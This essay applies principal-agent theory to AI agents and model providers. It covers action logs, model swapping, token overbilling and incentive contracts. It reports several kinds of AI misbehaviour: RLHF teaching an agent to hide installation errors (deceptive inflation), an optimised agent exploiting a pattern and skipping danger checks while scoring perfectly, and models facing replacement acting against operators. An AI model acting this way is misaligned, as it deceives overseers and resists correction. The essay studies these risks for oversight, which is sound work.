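A robot's actions begin as commands from its own software, so its operator can store every command at little cost. No device gives an employer a comparable record of a human worker's actions. But the command log is still only a proxy for what happened. It may show that a gripper closed on a glass with the right force, even though the glass was oily and slipped. To detect the slip, the operator needs a camera or a touch sensor, which can miss things just as a tracker does.

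UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, requires much less than a full log. A recorder must store the time of certain events, such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. An investigator can use this list to work out whether the driver or the system was in control when a car crashed. The list doesn't show how much room the system left to the car ahead on trips that ended safely, which is closer to what an insurer means by careful driving.

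The company that runs an automated vehicle often also controls the vehicle's log. If a city pays such a company to run a bus service, the company is the agent, and a log it can edit is little more reliable than a paper logbook. The city could require the vehicles to send their data straight to an outside party, as the trackers in Nairobi did. Or it could install its own trackers. These would record speed, braking and route without the company's help, but not what the vehicle's software detected on the road ahead.

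## Evidence from AI agents and their logs

A robot's command log may not show that a glass slipped. An AI agent that works only in software seems to avoid this problem because its commands are often the actions themselves. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, edit a file, search the web or send a message. The language model only writes the request, and a surrounding program called a harness carries it out and returns the result. The harness can therefore store every call with its time, inputs and result, without a separate tracker or inspector.

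A coding agent's log may list every file the agent opened, every line it changed and every test it ran. A client who suspects that the agent never ran the tests can check the log, whereas the requester in the first section had no way to check whether her proofreader skimmed the page.

A log of an agent's tool calls doesn't cover the computation the model does between calls. Suppose an agent opens a lease and then reports that the lease has no unusual clauses. The log shows that the agent opened the file, but not whether a strong or a weak model read the text or how much computation went into the reading, so the client can't tell careful reading from skimming.

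*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes how the same thing happens when one AI agent supervises others. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the supervisor doesn't know everything its subordinates have read. It can't learn much from a subordinate's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. And it usually sees an explanation written after the decision instead of the reasoning that led to it.

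Even a complete log may not show what an action meant. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fills in forms in a web browser. Its log may show that it clicked "submit" without showing that the click started a formal procedure or changed who could see a record. If a user tells the agent to update a project and it edits a colleague's file, the log shows the edit but not whether the user had authorised it.

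### Who writes the log

The model can write a summary of what it did, the harness can log each call as it happens, and the service that receives the call, such as an email provider, usually keeps its own records. The model's summary is the easiest to read but the least reliable, since the model is describing its own work. The harness log doesn't depend on the model's account, but whoever runs the harness can edit that log.

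If a client hires a company that runs the AI on its own computers, the company controls the log and could forge it, as the operator of an automated vehicle could. The client can protect herself by running the harness on her own machines or by comparing the company's log with the records of outside services. If the model runs on someone else's servers, neither method reveals the computation between calls.

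Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public sources on AI agents to see which safeguards the sources described. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the source describes | Clearly present | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
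| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Under their fairly strict definitions, asking the same model to check its own work didn't automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task alone didn't count as repair. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from an account of a working agent.

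The review covers only public information in the sources, so companies may have safeguards that it missed. One person did the coding, and the sample favoured technically detailed sources. The size of the gap also depends on the strict standard. If partial descriptions count, 60 sources describe traces and 40 describe an independent check. Still, a principal who relied on this literature would learn much more about recording an agent's actions than about verifying them.

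Shi and DiFranzo also warn against recording everything. A full log may contain private messages and passwords, and a long one may be useless to someone who needs to dispute a single action.

### Which model did the work

A provider can charge for a strong model and use a cheaper one. This is a hidden action, like skimming a page, because the provider saves money and any one answer may look fine.

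Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. These resellers are popular where the official service is expensive or unavailable. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with a "fingerprint" method, which compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

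A failed fingerprint test is good evidence of a swap but doesn't prove it. A low score might have another cause, such as an unstable connection. The three resellers were among the most popular, so the results may not apply to the other 14.

A provider who swaps the model on only some requests is harder to catch. If it swaps one in twenty, a client who checks 20 answers has a 36 percent chance of seeing only genuine ones. A more sensitive test catches more swaps but may also flag honest providers, because they can run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore requires its test to flag any honest provider at most 10 percent of the time.

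*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that a test can sometimes tell a model swap from a change of settings. When a provider replaced the model for every request, the test detected the swap but estimated that only 53 percent of the answers came from another model. When the provider only slightly changed how randomly the model chose its words, the estimate was 4 percent. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) studies how to check a model's identity using only the summaries of its reasoning that some services show users instead of the full text.

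A provider that passes one test may fail a later one. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined 20 relay services, which pass requests on to a model, and found that some changed between two rounds of testing. Some also returned tool calls that the user's instructions explicitly forbade. A client who runs her own harness should therefore check each tool call before the harness carries it out.

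### Whether the bill is right

Providers mostly charge by the token, and many models write a long chain of hidden reasoning before they answer. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the user pays for 2,624 reasoning tokens that she never sees. She knows how many tokens the provider reports, but not whether the model generated them.

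Even a user who sees all the text may be unsure of the token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A long word, for example, might be one token or three. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, since a provider who charges by the token earns more by reporting the longer split. If every character has the same price, the only pricing rule that removes this incentive is to charge by the character, and the user can count characters herself.

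Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for auditing the number of reasoning tokens a provider reports. One checks that the hidden text is relevant to the answer, another predicts the length of the reasoning from the answer, and the third looks for suspicious patterns in the reported counts. All three rely on evidence that the provider supplies or controls. Under the weakest method, a dishonest provider could inflate the count by an average of 1,469 percent without detection, which would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. Even when the user could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 51 percent.

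These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but they don't show whether real companies do it. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control. Such evidence could come from secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again.

A provider can also overcharge while using the right model and counting correctly, by secretly making the model write longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that normally makes answers longer. The addition has much less effect if the provider is already padding its answers. In trials on four models, the test detected padding about 85 percent of the time, averaged over providers who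 padded different shares of their answers, and it rarely flagged an honest service.

The same test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Nobody outside those companies knows how they set up their models, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deliberate padding. Charging by the character wouldn't solve this, because a padded answer also has more characters.

Most bills may still be roughly right. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared what several intermediaries charged for one model with the cost at public prices. Most charged about the expected amount, but one was off by 7.6 percent and another by 62.8 percent.

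### Paying for quality instead of tokens

A client who can't verify the model or the token count can pay for the quality of the result instead. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that privately chooses between two language models and how many tokens to use. The client sees only how accurate the work is and pays a fixed share of its value.

Each model has a maximum accuracy M, a rate k at which extra tokens bring it closer to that maximum, and a number of tokens b that it uses before it produces anything useful. With x tokens,

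accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−k(x − b))).

The agent keeps adding tokens until another one would cost more than the agent's share of the improvement. If the share is α and each token costs c, this happens at

x = b + (1/k) × ln(αMk/c).

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small models on two sets of test questions. The table applies their formulas to two of these models, versions of Llama with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The larger model costs four times as much per token, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the client.

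| Agent's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Smaller | 686 | 47% | 31 |
| 40% | Larger | 610 | 71% | 43 |

The agent switches models at a share of about 37 percent, and the client's profit jumps, as it did in the first section's example. After the switch, the agent uses fewer tokens but spends more than three times as much on them. Someone who saw only an accurate token log could therefore think the agent was making less effort, even though its work had improved.

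The researchers also replaced the formula with an agent that learned by trial and error over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each. For this pair of models, the agent learned to switch at about 41 percent. A client who trusted the formula and offered 40 percent would probably still have received the smaller model's work. For most other pairs, the agent also learned to switch within about 15 percent of the predicted point.

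Next, a simulated client tried 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the best. But the agent had already finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides learn at once. The client could also grade every answer, because the test questions had known solutions. When the researchers asked a stronger language model to make the agent's choices, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

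Sreenivas and Larson build on contracts for text generation by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in which the agent chooses from a list of language models and the client doesn't know what each one costs to run. One kind of contract pays a fixed sum if the text reaches a given level of quality. Suppose a strong model's summaries pass the client's review 60 percent of the time and a weak model's pass 20 percent of the time. If the strong model costs 1 cent more per summary, a payment of 2.5 cents for each pass is enough to make the agent use it. If the client knows only that the extra cost is at most 2 cents, she can pay 5 cents for each pass to be sure the agent uses the strong model. Not knowing the agent's cost therefore raises her expected payment from 1.5 to 3 cents per summary.

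### Hidden effort in teams of language models

The agent in that experiment was a program built to maximise its reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to incentives when their effort mainly helps someone else.

In the main version of the game, two agents each choose an option for their own case. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent first either answers a simple question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 to look up the unsafe option in the other's case. An agent that looks it up can then post an anonymous warning. If both agents' final choices are correct, the team earns a further reward. The game is based on a 1982 model by Holmström, in which members of a team make too little effort because each bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only part of the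 benefit.

To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script and varied both the cost of looking and the model's share of the team reward. A model that cares only about its own payoff should look when

its share > 0.35 + cost of looking.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, a model should look if its share is above 45 percent. Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine costs. Three of them switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they looked when their share was 5 percentage points below that point, at it, and 5 points above it.

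| Model | Below | At | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, looked more than half the time however small their share. Fable looked in 98 percent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. Opus looked in 46 percent of them, so for some larger losses it must have looked more often than it did just below the switching point. All five models correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff at least 99.7 percent of the time, so they had not misunderstood the game. In their written explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that protecting the other agent mattered more.

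Fable behaved very differently in the full game, where it played without a scripted partner. At a cost of 0.15, it looked only 6 percent of the time, and its team never succeeded at any cost level. Sol again responded to incentives, looking 99 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 4 percent at 0.40. How a model responds to pay in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how it will respond in another.

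Malenfant ran the full game with 18 models, and half never succeeded as a team. Low effort didn't explain every failure, since some models looked up the danger but didn't pass it on, and others couldn't follow the required format.

A further experiment shows that outcomes can be misleading. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, but it used only 0.3 percent of its opportunities to look, down from 51 percent. In these games, the option that appeared most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

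A principal who saw only the perfect results would have had no reason to suspect that the agents had stopped checking for danger, but a log of their actions would have shown it at once. Malenfant fixed the problem by rewriting the instructions again, this time using sets of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so that no shortcut could win them all. Muse then checked every time and succeeded every time, even when the pattern changed.

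### Training on what an evaluator sees

Developers often train language models with human feedback. An evaluator compares two examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the kind she prefers more likely. If she sees only part of what the model did, she is in much the same position as a principal who can't see the agent's action.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what this training produces. They compare the true value of a model's behaviour with its apparent value, which is the value the evaluator would expect given what she sees and what she assumes about the rest. On average,

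apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Ordinary training maximises the apparent value. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the result can differ from the best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the model increases the evaluator's average overestimate and so appears to do better.
- **Overjustification** means that the model reduces the evaluator's average underestimate, but does less valuable work as a result.

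Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a failure with no message is worth −4 because she discovers it later. If the agent doesn't try, the outcome is worth 0. The evaluator sees only the messages. When there is no message, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it didn't try.

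| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and reports any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The agent needn't intend to deceive, since the definition covers only the effect on the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator thought that silence meant a hidden failure more than half the time, open reporting would look best to her, so training would favour it.

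An agent that overjustifies is like a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser proving that he worked hard, which leaves no time to plan the next step. In another example from the paper, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent adds a long report that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator doesn't accept a lack of messages as evidence of success, the agent learns to write the report. But an evaluator who does accept it teaches the agent to skip the installation, since that produces no message either.

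Lang and colleagues prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and training picks a suboptimal behaviour over an optimal one, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen behaviour has a lower true value but a higher apparent value than the optimal one, so the overestimate must have risen or the underestimate fallen.

A developer could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In four small simulations, ordinary training always produced the wrong behaviour. Training that took account of the evaluator's limited view produced the right behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes when she sees nothing, which would be difficult with real people. Even with this knowledge, the developer may be unable to learn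 what she values. If two kinds of success look identical to her, no number of comparisons can reveal that she values one more than the other.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that a program that learns to predict an evaluator's ratings should be given only the information she had, so that it doesn't attribute her ratings to events she didn't know about. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight to improve feedback from people who misjudge how an AI's advice will affect them later. A complete log doesn't help an evaluator who reads only a summary of it, and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that evaluators may lack the time to examine everything an agent did.

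### Does the theory fit AI agents?

Contract theory assumes that agents work for pay, but an AI model earns no wage, and its aims, if it has any, come from training. Rauba and colleagues argue that the theory still applies, because AI agents have private information and can develop goals that conflict with their users' goals. As evidence, they cite simulations in which models facing replacement acted against their operators' interests. They suggest that designers borrow tools such as better monitoring, rewards based on outcomes and tests that screen out unsuitable agents.

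*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an online essay, is more sceptical. It accepts that the lack of a wage may not matter much, because something else an AI cares about, such as computing power, could replace the wage. But this works only if the AI wants computing power for its own purposes, and a developer would have to establish that for each model.

How well the theory fits depends on who the agent is. It applies directly to a company that sells access to a model, because the company has costs, revenue and actions that its customers can't see. Most of the evidence on bills and swapped models concerns such companies.

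Training fits the theory less exactly. In the installation example, the agent hides errors because training has made that behaviour more common, whether or not it wants a reward. The theory can therefore help predict what a reward system will produce, even if it is wrong about the agent's motives. Other parts of the theory apply less easily to training. A worker will refuse a job unless he expects the pay to at least make up for his effort, but a developer doesn't have to make training worthwhile for the model. She can also change how the model tends to behave, whereas an employer usually has to take a worker's preferences as given.

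Promising a reward to a model that has already been trained is the most doubtful case. Malenfant's results suggest that some models respond to a stated payoff almost exactly as the theory predicts, while others largely ignore it. The rewards were points in a game, so it isn't clear whether these models would respond similarly to incentives in real work.

The essay's more serious objections concern AI systems more capable than the people who use them. The essay reports finding only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the agent cannot find a harmful shortcut she never considered. The essay reports the economist Daniel Garrett's view that it is easy to write a model in which she rewards such a shortcut by mistake, and that economists may have paid little attention to the idea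 because the result is so obvious. Carroll's theorem on linear contracts allows for unknown actions, but it protects only the profit that the principal measures, so the agent could still cause harm that her measure leaves out.

The essay also notes that small changes in assumptions can greatly change the conclusions in this field, and that most models assume someone can enforce the contract. It responds that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. This assumes that people would notice the problem in time and could still stop.

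The principal can also run the same software agent many times on the same task, which she can rarely do with a human worker. Averaging the results for each contract would bring her closer to the easier case in the first section. She can also include tasks whose answers she already knows. But both methods work only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work and the provider keeps using the same model.
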